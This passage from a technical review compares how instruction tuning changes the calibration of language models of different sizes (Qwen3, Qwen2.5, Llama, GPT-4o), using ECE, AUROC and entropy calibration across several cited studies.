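In the table, tuning seems to have improved calibration when models wrote out their reasoning, but less so in larger models. The error fell by 0.131 in the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.077 in the 8-billion and 0.048 in the 14-billion. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned about mathematics, and that tuned models were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

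If the three Qwen3 models follow this pattern throughout, tuning moved them from underconfidence to overconfidence. The 4-billion-parameter model's confidence went from 0.230 below its accuracy to 0.099 above it, a shift of 0.329. Tuning raised confidence relative to accuracy by almost the same amount in the other two models, with a shift of 0.329 at 8 billion parameters and 0.356 at 14 billion. The smaller fall in error comes mainly from how far each model's confidence ended up above its accuracy.

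The underconfidence arises because the most common answer can be right even when many replies disagree with it. Suppose 30 of 50 replies to each question are right and the other 20 make various mistakes. The most common answer is then always right, but its share is only 60%, so the calibration error is 0.40 even though the error rate, and therefore the ceiling, is zero. Something similar happened on GSM8K, where both base and tuned models were underconfident when they reasoned.

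Whether this is a fault depends on how someone uses the model. If 30 of 50 sampled replies are correct, a confidence of 60% is exactly right for a user who reads a single reply, but much too low for one who takes the most common answer. Sampling agreement can therefore describe the reliability of one reply well and still look badly calibrated under the study's definition of accuracy.

Among underconfident configurations, calibration error also had little correlation with accuracy, except that it tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues are unsure whether that fall is robust. Even so, a larger model could look better calibrated because its accuracy is closer to 100%, regardless of how tuning affected it.

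Sampling agreement remains useful for tuned models that reason. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared it with confidence taken from the base model, using five sizes of Qwen3 and five datasets. Confidence from the base model performed much worse across all the models and datasets, so the benefit Tan and colleagues found from scoring replies with the base model may not extend to long reasoning.

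### Sampling at other temperatures

Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 for all their results, because their theory applies to that setting. Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often. With two single-token answers at 70% and 30%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the larger share to about 84%. The base model, which is calibrated at temperature 1, would therefore not be calibrated at 0.5.

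*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* reports that methods with a fixed temperature systematically miscalibrate confidence in the meaning of answers, and proposes fitting a single temperature instead. Fitting it separately for the base and tuned versions at each size would extend the comparison of temperatures to free-form answers.

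## A Qwen3 size sweep in which post-training improved calibration

Most studies find that alignment tuning harms calibration. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* that post-training instead improved it at every size of Qwen3. Their detailed results support this when the models state their confidence as a number. But when confidence comes from token probabilities, calibration got worse at all six sizes for which they tested a base model.

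### Three measures from one reply

Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions and up to ten answer options. The Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, but the size comparison covers only the seven with up to 32 billion. Six of those came in three versions: base, tuned, and tuned with thinking mode on, in which the model reasons at length before replying.

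Every model received the same prompt. It asked for a short step-by-step explanation, the letter of the answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, all in a fixed format. It also told the model to hedge its answer if it was uncertain. Tao and colleagues took three measures of confidence from the same reply:

- **Token probability:** the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to all the tokens in its reply.
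- **Stated number:** the confidence the model wrote down.
- **Hedging:** a score from 0 to 1 for how certain the reply sounds. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, assigned the score after the researchers had removed the stated number.

For a reply of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the token-probability measure is

$$\text{confidence} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n\right)^{1/n}.$$

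This measure mostly reflects how predictable the reply's wording is under the model, whereas option probability uses only the answer letter. For example, if a reply has 100 tokens and the model gave the letter a probability of 50% and every other token 100%, the measured confidence would be 0.5 to the power of 1/100, or more than 99%.

### Calibration at each size

The table gives the base model's figure first, then the figure for the tuned model without thinking mode. There are no results for a 32-billion-parameter base model.

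| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated number | ECE, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 27.5% / 24.8% | 0.546 / 0.579 | 0.711 / 0.663 | 0.321 / 0.356 |
| 1.7B | 37.4% / 39.9% | 0.435 / 0.539 | 0.539 / 0.499 | 0.334 / 0.337 |
| 4B | 52.6% / 52.9% | 0.324 / 0.418 | 0.403 / 0.370 | 0.329 / 0.328 |
| 8B | 55.6% / 58.7% | 0.310 / 0.363 | 0.359 / 0.320 | 0.307 / 0.299 |
| 14B | 59.3% / 63.2% | 0.270 / 0.292 | 0.335 / 0.266 | 0.284 / 0.247 |
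| 30B (mixture of experts) | 60.4% / 66.2% | 0.253 / 0.269 | 0.324 / 0.264 | 0.269 / 0.243 |
| 32B | – / 69.7% | – / 0.149 | – / 0.228 | – / 0.218 |

Larger tuned models had a lower ECE on all three measures. Tao and colleagues add that the gains levelled off and that the 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with larger ones. This is true of AUROC for the stated number, which rose from 0.526 in the smallest tuned model to 0.712 at 8 billion parameters and was 0.689 at 32 billion. But ECE kept falling beyond 8 billion, and AUROC for token probability was only 0.572 at 8 billion, lower than at 4 billion.

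Higher accuracy explains almost all of the improvement in the calibration of the models' stated confidence. From the smallest tuned model to the largest, accuracy rose by 0.449 and ECE fell by 0.435. If the tuned models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average stated confidence was between 90% and 93% at all seven sizes.

### What post-training changed

The next table breaks down the calibration loss as the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy, again assuming overconfidence throughout.

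| Qwen3 model | Change in accuracy | Token probability: change in confidence | Token probability: loss | Stated number: change in confidence | Stated number: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.027 | +0.006 | +0.033 | −0.075 | −0.048 |
| 1.7B | +0.025 | +0.129 | +0.104 | −0.015 | −0.040 |
| 4B | +0.003 | +0.097 | +0.094 | −0.030 | −0.033 |
| 8B | +0.031 | +0.084 | +0.053 | −0.008 | −0.039 |
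| 14B | +0.039 | +0.061 | +0.022 | −0.030 | −0.069 |
| 30B | +0.058 | +0.074 | +0.016 | −0.002 | −0.060 |

When confidence was measured by token probability, tuning reduced calibration most at 1.7 billion parameters, and the loss shrank steadily in larger models. The 30-billion-parameter model lost only about a sixth as much calibration as the 4-billion-parameter model. Tuning raised its confidence three quarters as much, but its accuracy also rose more, which offset most of the increase in confidence.

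For the stated number, the improvement was larger at 14 and 30 billion parameters than at the smaller sizes, but it didn't grow steadily with size. At 8 and 30 billion, nearly all of it came from higher accuracy. The hedging measure worsened by 0.035 in the smallest model and improved by 0.037 at 14 billion. The changes at the sizes in between were too small to distinguish from chance.

AUROC gives clearer evidence that larger models gained more from tuning. Tuning raised the AUROC of the stated number at every size, and the gain grew steadily from 0.025 in the smallest model to 0.096 in the 30-billion-parameter one. The AUROC of token probability barely changed in the smallest model but rose by 0.175 in the 30-billion one. Tuning therefore made the larger models' token probabilities too high overall but better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

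Tao and colleagues do not explain why they claim a lower ECE on all three measures. The claim would fit thinking mode much better. Compared with the base models, thinking mode lowered the token-probability ECE by 0.17 to 0.24 at every size and also lowered the other two ECEs, except the hedging ECE in the smallest model.

The models may also have been tuned differently depending on their size. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained the smaller models partly by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. That could be why the tuned 32-billion-parameter model has an ECE on token probability little more than half that of the 14- and 30-billion-parameter models.

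### Why other studies found the opposite

The findings on token probability do not contradict each other. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured option probability, they also found that Qwen3 lost calibration in tuning, and that the loss was smaller at 30 billion parameters than at 4 billion.

The real conflict is over stated confidence, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found was worse calibrated after tuning at both sizes. But they scored the model's confidence in each of the four options, only one of which is right, whereas Tao and colleagues scored only its confidence in the answer it chose. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer it judges would have an ECE of 0.65 in the first design. In the second, its ECE would be 0.30 if it got 60% of the questions right.

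Converting the ECEs into average confidence shows where the two studies differ. The averages were calculated for this report, assuming overconfidence at every level.

| Qwen3 model | Base: Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Base: Tao and colleagues | Tuned: Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Tuned: Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 70% | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| 30B | 65% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

The tuned models appear to state the same confidence in both studies, despite the different questions and prompts, but the base models do not. Whether tuning seems to help or harm stated confidence in Qwen3 therefore depends mainly on how the researchers obtained a confidence score from the base model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues supplied an answer and compared the probabilities of the permitted replies about it, while Tao and colleagues let the model write its own explanation, answer and confidence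 score.

An independent check on other models also had mixed results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. It measured confidence both by the relative likelihood of the answer options and by asking each model for the probability that its answer was correct. Tuning raised the ECE of the likelihoods in all nine comparisons but lowered the ECE of the stated probabilities in six, including all three for Qwen2.5-7B.

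On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE by making the model more confident. The base model got 80.6% right, but its stated confidence averaged only 49.6%. After tuning, the average was 60.4%, which was closer to the model's accuracy. If the Qwen3 base models were also underconfident on some questions, the 93% in the table is too high. Proskurina and colleagues tested only one size per family, so their results can't show a trend with model size.

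*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites the Qwen3 sweep as general evidence that stated confidence separates a model's correct answers from its errors less well than token probabilities do. In the sweep, this held at six of the seven sizes in thinking mode. Without thinking mode, stated confidence ranked answers at least as well as token probabilities did in the tuned models with 4 billion or more parameters.

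### How the required format affects the comparison

Base models have had little training in following instructions, so a fixed reply format can put them at a disadvantage. The Qwen3 base models may cope better than most, because their pre-training text included synthetic question-and-answer pairs and instructions, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. They still seem to break formats more often than tuned models. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives what appears to be the share of replies in the required format on four sets of competition mathematics: 78% to 84% for the 1.7-billion-parameter base model and 95% to 99% for the tuned 4-billion-parameter model.

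Tao and colleagues dropped every reply from which their program could not extract an answer and a confidence. This removed 17% of replies on average, and up to 5,000 of the 12,032 for Qwen3-0.6B. Dropping replies can make a model look better calibrated. Suppose a model is always 90% confident and gets 50 of 100 questions right, so its ECE is 0.40. If 20 of its replies are dropped for breaking the format and only 4 of those are right, the remaining 80 are 57.5% accurate and the ECE falls to 0.325.

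To check that dropping questions had not affected the results, Tao and colleagues scored GPT-4.1 mini on random subsets of the questions, balanced by subject. The ECE and AUROC were stable as long as the subset held at least half of the questions. This shows that a smaller sample is large enough, but a test on random subsets cannot detect bias if the dropped questions are harder than the rest, as they probably are.

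The results in thinking mode offer some evidence of that bias. Some replies were lost because the model ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, which is more likely on hard questions. Tao and colleagues report thinking-mode accuracies of 69.5%, 76.6% and 84.0% for the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The developers' figures, in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), are 58.1%, 70.4% and 74.6%. Without thinking mode, Tao and colleagues' accuracies were 2 to 5 points below the developers', so their version of the test was not simply easier.

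The effect on calibration could be large. The 8-billion-parameter model in thinking mode had an ECE of 0.073 for the stated number, which implies an average confidence of about 91%. If its confidence stayed the same but its accuracy were the 74.6% reported by the developers, its ECE would be about 0.17.

The results also help show how averaging over many tokens affects measured confidence. For the tuned Qwen3 models, Tao and colleagues drew ten more replies per question and measured how often these agreed with the original answer. At 4 billion parameters, the ECE was 0.258 when confidence was measured by agreement and 0.418 when it was measured by token probability. Because both measures cover the same answers, these errors imply that the model's confidence was 79% by agreement and 95% by token probability. Averaging over the whole reply therefore made the model look much more certain than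 the agreement among its answers suggested. There are no such figures for the base models, so the results don't show whether averaging also distorts the calibration loss.

The effect of reasoning is harder to isolate. Thinking mode can be compared with a short explanation, but every reply contained at least an explanation, so no condition matches the one in which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read off the answer letter immediately. The effect of the format cannot be tested, because every model had the same prompt and the number of dropped replies is not broken down by model.

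A better design would vary the format separately from the tuning. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which concerns decisions rather than calibration, tests base and aligned models both with and without the chat template. It also ends each prompt partway through a structured answer, so the model only has to fill in the decision. This would largely remove the base models' trouble with formats. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) warns that using a plain text-completion prompt for every model could instead bias a comparison against tuned models.

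### Rule-breaking answers and the hedging score

On the hedging measure, small models seemed better than large ones at telling right answers from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.763 for the smallest tuned model and 0.705 for the largest. Tao and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following. Small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and the judge model tended to give such replies low confidence scores. Many of these replies were also wrong, so low scores often went to wrong answers for a reason unrelated to the model's own uncertainty.

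The judge's own knowledge may have contributed. Llama 4 Maverick received both the question and the reply, and it answers 78.7% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Its instructions were to judge only how certain the reply sounded, but it might still have scored an obviously wrong explanation lower.

Tao and colleagues tested the judge on short sentences in which a named person believes something is "highly likely", "doubtful" and so on, and the judge put the phrases in a sensible order. AUROC depends only on that order, but ECE depends on the exact values the judge assigns. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models largely share people's ordering of such phrases but not their calibration, so part of the hedging ECE may come from the judge's scoring.

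### Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.1

Tao and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.1 as accurate but poorly calibrated, which would be evidence against the idea that calibration simply improves with size. Their detailed results only partly support that description.

| Tuned model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated number | ECE, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 0.366 | 0.361 | 0.334 |
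| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 0.215 | 0.282 | 0.253 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.2% | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.183 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 |

Llama 3.1 405B had a lower ECE than both smaller models on every measure. As a share of each model's ceiling, its ECE for token probability was the same as the 70-billion-parameter model's, at 55%, but its ECE for the stated number was lower, at 59% compared with 72%. GPT-4.1 had the lowest token-probability ECE of any model that answered without extended reasoning, but its ECE for the stated number was 84% of its ceiling.

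Both models look poorly calibrated mainly in comparison with Qwen3-235B in thinking mode, whose ECE was between 0.015 and 0.048. Tao and colleagues describe that model's calibration as excellent despite a moderate accuracy of 67%, but their table lists its accuracy as 88.0%, the second highest of all. The two figures would be consistent if about a quarter of its replies were unusable and were counted as wrong in only one of the calculations. Its low ECE, like the 88.0% accuracy, would then cover only the questions with usable replies.

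## The entropy of generated text before and after instruction tuning

The studies so far compare a model's confidence with the correctness of its answers. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, instead compare the uncertainty in the text a model writes with how well the model predicts text written by people. They found that base models of every size were too uncertain. Instruction tuning reduced the uncertainty, and the largest models ended up too certain. This could mean that tuning affects larger models more strongly, but the pattern does not hold in every model family, and the comparison does not test whether answers are right.

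### Entropy, log loss and the gap between them

A model gives some probability to every text it could write. The negative logarithm of that probability is the text's surprisal, which is high for improbable texts. Entropy is the average surprisal of texts the model writes itself. Log loss, the quantity that pre-training minimizes, is the average surprisal of texts that people wrote. The entropy calibration error (EntCE) is the distance between the two:

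$$H = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{Y} \sim \hat{p}}\left[-\log \hat{p}(\hat{Y})\right], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\left[-\log \hat{p}(Y)\right], \qquad \text{EntCE} = |H - L|$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the model's distribution over continuations of a prompt and $p^*$ is the distribution of human continuations. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced this form of calibration in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. Cao and colleagues average both quantities over prompts and over the tokens in each text.

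Suppose a sentence has only two possible next words, and 80% of human writers choose the first. The table shows three invented models that give this word different probabilities. All logarithms are natural.

| Probability of the first word | Entropy | Log loss | Entropy minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.59 | +0.08 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.64 | −0.44 |

The first model is too uncertain and the third too certain. With two options, the difference has a simple form. If the model gives its preferred word a probability $c$ with log-odds $\ell$, and a share $a$ of writers choose that word, then

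$$H - L = (a - c)\,\ell.$$

This is the usual gap between accuracy and confidence, multiplied by the log-odds, where "accuracy" here means agreement with human writers. The multiplication gives overconfidence more weight when confidence is high. A gap of ten percentage points adds 0.04 to the error at 60% confidence and 0.29 at 95%.

Entropy calibration is a looser requirement than ordinary calibration because it concerns only averages. Cao and colleagues derive it from the ordinary definition by replacing right and wrong with log loss, then dropping the requirement that uncertainty match loss at each level of uncertainty. A model that is too certain about half its texts and too uncertain by the same amount about the other half could therefore have an error of zero.

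Text with too little or too much entropy has visible faults. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts from the base model Qwen2.5-14B by entropy. The lowest-entropy excerpts were repetitive or copied from the training data, and the highest-entropy ones were incoherent. MAUVE, an automatic score for how closely generated text resembles human text, was also worse at both extremes.

### Base models from 0.4 to 72 billion parameters

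Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models from four families: Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human text and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The texts were Wikipedia articles (WikiText), stories from Reddit (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests), with 5,000 examples in each test. For stories and solutions, the model also received the writing prompt or programming problem before the 128 tokens.

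The entropy of the models' generated text was higher than their log loss on human text at all sizes, and the gap widened as the text grew longer. Log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly over a passage, while entropy per token kept rising. Braverman and colleagues had seen the same rise in GPT-2 and an older type of network.

The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. In pre-training, a model predicts each token from the human text before it. When it generates text, it predicts from its own output, so one odd token makes the next prediction less reliable. Braverman and colleagues proved that the entropy at step $t$ can differ from the log loss by as much as $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the model is from the true distribution. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the limit is 0.11 at the first token and about 1.0 at the hundredth.

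To find out whether larger models avoid this problem, Cao and colleagues fitted a power law to each model family, in which the error is proportional to the number of parameters raised to some exponent. An exponent of zero means size makes no difference, and a more negative exponent means the error falls faster as models grow. With an exponent of −0.1, a model ten times as large has an error 21% smaller, and cutting the error to a tenth would take a model ten billion times as large. At the same exponent, the error would fall by only 39% across the Qwen2.5 range, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

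| Dataset | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Overall, the exponent was about −0.05 for the two text datasets and −0.3 for code, where a tenfold increase in size halves the error. The newer families improved faster than the older ones. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families' developers added a late stage of pre-training on better and less varied data, but most of these developers have not published the details.

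The predictions come from a simplified theory in which a model goes off course whenever it writes a token that appeared only once in its training data. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of writing such a rare token scales with the number of training tokens $m$ as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. In ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and the chance barely falls with more data, which keeps bringing in new rare tokens. Code has fewer rare tokens, with an $\alpha$ of 1.5, so errors should fall faster.

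The measured exponents do not depend on the theory, but their match with it is weaker evidence than it looks. The match rests on three datasets, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, and the theory describes growth in training data, whereas the experiment varied model size. The two are interchangeable only if larger models see proportionally more data, but the Pythia models all trained on the same text. The formula also requires $\alpha$ to be above 1, and WikiText's is 0.918, so the prediction that error on WikiText grows with size should not be taken literally.

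### What instruction tuning does to the two averages

Cao and colleagues then compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version, leaving out Pythia, which has no tuned version. They also sampled from the base models at temperatures of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For each version of a model, they plotted entropy minus log loss against log loss. A positive difference means the model is too uncertain, and a negative one means it is too certain.

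Lower temperatures reduced entropy and raised log loss, and instruction tuning generally did the same. Both changes lower the difference, entropy minus log loss. For example, a hypothetical base model with an entropy of 3.0 and a log loss of 2.5 has an error of 0.5. If tuning brings both to 2.7, the error disappears, but the model predicts human text worse than before. Part of the apparent improvement in calibration therefore comes from a worse log loss.

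Cao and colleagues treat this rise in log loss as a loss of diversity. A model's log loss rises when it concentrates probability on a few typical continuations, because it then gives very low probability to the unusual texts that people also write.

In Qwen2.5, tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss more in larger models, and the largest ended with entropy below log loss. Cao and colleagues show these results only in plots, for 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters in the main text and for all seven sizes in an appendix. They give no numbers for individual models, so the direction of the trend is clearer than its strength.

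Cao and colleagues also report that the pattern is not robust across model families. In Llama 3, tuning seemed to increase the calibration error instead of reducing it. They suspect that the Llama 3 tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is misconfigured, because others have also had trouble with these models. They hope to redo the plots once the problem is fixed. Until they do, only Llama 2, with three sizes, can be used to check the Qwen2.5 results.

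It may be possible in principle to lower a model's entropy without making it worse at predicting human text. Cao and colleagues prove that entropy can be calibrated without raising log loss, provided that another model can accurately predict how uncertain the rest of a text will be after each possible next token. Their method makes tokens that lead to high uncertainty less probable. It is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

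### Whether size amplifies the effect of tuning

These results suggest that base models start out too uncertain, that a moderate increase in certainty from tuning improves their calibration, and that a larger increase makes them overconfident. If tuning increases certainty more in larger models, only they will become overconfident. Tuning would then affect larger models more, contrary to the studies of option probability, in which larger models usually lost less calibration.

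Overshooting alone would be poor evidence for this, because large and small models start from different points. At the exponent of −0.13 for the newer families, a 72-billion-parameter base model would have about 40% less error on text than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. On code, it would have about 74% less. Suppose the small model starts at +0.50 and the large one at +0.30, and tuning lowers both by 0.40. The small model ends at +0.10 and the large one at −0.10, so only the large model overshoots, even though tuning moved both equally.

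The same example shows why the size of the error can mislead. Both tuned models have an EntCE of 0.10, so tuning appears to have improved the small model by 0.40 and the large one by 0.20. The same problem arose with the Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

However, differences in starting point cannot fully explain the Qwen2.5 results, because entropy and log loss also changed more in the larger models. The temperature that brought the error to zero was similar at all sizes, so the larger models were not simply more sensitive to any sharpening of their probabilities. If tuning had acted like the same reduction in temperature at every size, its effects should have been similar across sizes too.

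The remaining explanation is the tuning itself. Cao and colleagues used the developer's released models, and the developer may have trained the larger ones on different data or for longer. They say that more controlled instruction tuning is needed to explore the relationship with size. A researcher could tune several sizes of one model family on the same data, then find the temperature at which each base model's text has the same entropy as its tuned version's. If that temperature were lower for larger models, the result would support amplification.

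The choice of human text also affects the measured error. A tuned model that has learned an assistant's style may assign lower probability to Reddit stories because they are written differently. Its log loss would rise and its error would fall below zero, even if it were no more certain about any fact. Larger models might learn the new style more thoroughly, which would produce the trend in Qwen2.5 even if they were no more overconfident in their answers.

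A smaller concern is that Cao and colleagues generated text with the full models but calculated its probabilities with versions compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Compression slightly changes a model's probabilities, and this could distort comparisons between models of different sizes if it affects small models differently from large ones.

### Uncertain text and uncertain answers

Entropy calibration does not depend on whether the text is true. If 80% of people who write about a subject repeat a misconception, a model that repeats it 80% of the time can be perfectly calibrated in this sense. Entropy also counts differences in wording, which sampling agreement ignores. A model that always answers "Paris" but phrases the reply in ten ways has some entropy even though there is no uncertainty about its answer.

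This difference explains how the same kind of base model can be well calibrated in one study and poorly calibrated in another. Nakkiran and colleagues found Qwen2.5 and other base models well calibrated on short answers, where few errors can accumulate. The excess entropy that Cao and colleagues found builds up over hundreds of tokens. It might contribute to the underconfidence of base models that write out their reasoning, by causing more of their replies to go wrong.

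Instruction tuning can reduce entropy even when no answer is correct, so a model can become much more certain without becoming overconfident about any fact. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined how models choose among whole numbers. Given 30 numbers, the base models Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B chose almost evenly, with entropy equal to that of a uniform random choice among about 25 and 26 numbers respectively. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy in every pair of models tested, sometimes until the model always gave the same number. That number differed between models, and the base model's choices did not predict it.

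Tuning can lower the entropy of a model's answers while making its text more varied. Proskurina and colleagues compared changes in the entropy of a model's choice among answer options with changes in the variety of words in its explanations. When tuning made models more certain of their choice, the variety of words sometimes fell and sometimes rose, depending on the model and the measure of variety. Tuned models also wrote longer explanations in every comparison. Word variety is a cruder measure than entropy, but the results suggest that the variety of a model's text is not a reliable guide to its confidence in its answers.

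Evidence from writing style does not settle the role of size either. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found no significant correlation between model size and a measure of stylistic divergence (ρ = 0.21, p = 0.49). Tuning raised the measure by 174% in Llama 3.2 3B and lowered it by 14% in Llama 3.1 8B, the opposite of the pattern expected if larger size amplified the effect. But neither change was statistically significant. Even a thirteenfold rise in OLMo-1B was not significant, so the test has little power to detect a difference between sizes.

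## Chat and frontier models compared without their base models

Many comparisons of large and small models cover only finished chat models, without their base models. They can show how well calibrated the chat models are, but not how much calibration they lost in tuning. The larger model usually has lower calibration error, and much of that advantage comes from its higher accuracy. When models state their confidence as a number, the average is often similar for large and small models.

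### Fourteen chat models on five question sets

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning harms calibration and that the harm does not shrink as models become more capable. They tested 14 chat models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Yi at two or three sizes each, on up to 6,000 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets. They measured the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options.

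The conclusion about capability is based on the correlation of −0.21 between accuracy and ECE, which was not significant. With only 14 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.36. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of this size would detect it less than half the time. The correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC is much more certain, with an interval from about 0.54 to 0.94. Several of the models belong to the same family, so both intervals are probably too narrow.

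Tuning could have affected the models unequally even if the true correlation were zero. Accuracy ranged from 29.1% for Falcon 7B to 86.6% for GPT-4 Turbo, so the error rate, which limits how much ECE overconfidence can produce, fell from 0.709 to 0.134. An ECE of 0.10 would be 14% of the first limit and 75% of the second. If ECE really is flat, more capable models therefore reach a larger share of their maximum possible overconfidence.

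Pooling the families could also hide a trend within each one. Luo and colleagues later found that ECE fell with size in both Llama 3 and Yi-1.5. Plaut and colleagues show each model's ECE only in a plot, so readers can't easily break down their results by family.

A more basic problem is that Plaut and colleagues measured no base models. To claim that fine-tuning damages calibration, they relied on Kadavath and colleagues' finding that Anthropic's base models were well calibrated. But Kadavath and colleagues also found that larger base models had lower ECEs. If the same is true of the base models behind the 14 chat models, and the chat models' ECE stays flat as capability rises, then the calibration loss grows with capability. This would be a stronger claim than the one Plaut and colleagues made, but the findings support it only if results from one developer's base models apply to other developers'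 chat models.

The AUROC results do allow comparisons within families:

| Family | Sizes | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 7B / 40B | 29.1% / 44.2% | 0.518 / 0.596 |
| Llama 2 | 7B / 13B / 70B | 40.6% / 46.7% / 58.3% | 0.573 / 0.601 / 0.694 |
| Llama 3 | 8B / 70B | 58.6% / 78.4% | 0.712 / 0.817 |
| Yi | 6B / 34B | 52.1% / 69.0% | 0.668 / 0.675 |

The larger model was better at ranking its answers in every family, though only barely in Yi. Plaut and colleagues suggest that extra parameters may help only by making a model more capable overall. Llama 3 8B was as accurate as Llama 2 70B and had a slightly higher AUROC, with about a ninth of the parameters. Across the 12 models of known size, AUROC correlated less strongly with size (0.58) than with accuracy.

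Accuracy doesn't determine AUROC either. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo both answered about 67% of the questions correctly, but their AUROCs were 0.599 and 0.757.

Good ranking can make up for some of the damage to calibration. In a further test, models lost two points for a wrong answer, gained one for a right answer, and scored zero if they abstained. The researchers used 20 labelled questions to choose the confidence below which each model abstained. Llama 3 8B rose from −24.3 to 10.3 points per 100 questions, and Llama 3 70B from 35.2 to 46.5. The smaller model gained more because it had more wrong answers to avoid.

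### Small and large models that state their confidence

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked nine tuned models for short factual answers and a confidence in each. The questions came from TriviaQA, the very hard SimpleQA, and FaVIQ, which is based on questions from real people looking for information. Two pairs of models allow a comparison by size: GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o, and Llama 3 8B with 70B. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o mini's size, but Chhikara assumes it has 8 billion parameters.

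The table lists the smaller model first. The implied average confidence is again accuracy plus ECE. If a model is not overconfident throughout, this sum is only an upper limit on its average confidence.

| Question set | Models | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o mini / GPT-4o | 8.5% / 35.1% | 0.750 / 0.450 | 83% / 80% |
| SimpleQA | Llama 3 8B / 70B | 4.8% / 12.7% | 0.810 / 0.760 | 86% / 89% |
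| FaVIQ | GPT-4o mini / GPT-4o | 47.2% / 56.2% | 0.426 / 0.315 | 90% / 88% |
| FaVIQ | Llama 3 8B / 70B | 30.9% / 45.0% | 0.587 / 0.463 | 90% / 91% |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o mini / GPT-4o | 81.1% / 89.7% | 0.104 / 0.071 | 92% / 97% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B / 70B | 67.4% / 82.9% | 0.221 / 0.070 | 90% / 90% |

The larger model had the lower ECE in all six comparisons, but the two models' average confidence differed by at most about five points. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 70B's ECE was 0.151 lower than Llama 3 8B's, and its accuracy was 0.155 higher. GPT-4o was the only larger model that seems to have been less confident than the smaller one, by two or three points on SimpleQA and FaVIQ. That difference is too small to be sure of, because some SimpleQA replies contained no answer, and if the ECE excludes them, the implied confidence on SimpleQA rises by up to three points.

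The share of the ceiling is misleading here because it depends on accuracy. If confidence stays at 90%, the share falls as accuracy rises, because the gap between the two narrows. The share stays nearly constant only when confidence is close to 100%. The drop from 68% to 41% for Llama 3 on TriviaQA therefore doesn't show that tuning distorted the larger model much less.

Newer models of the same size can also be better calibrated. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.153, which closes almost half the gap between Llama 3 8B and 70B. Its accuracy was 75.5%, and its implied confidence was again about 91%.

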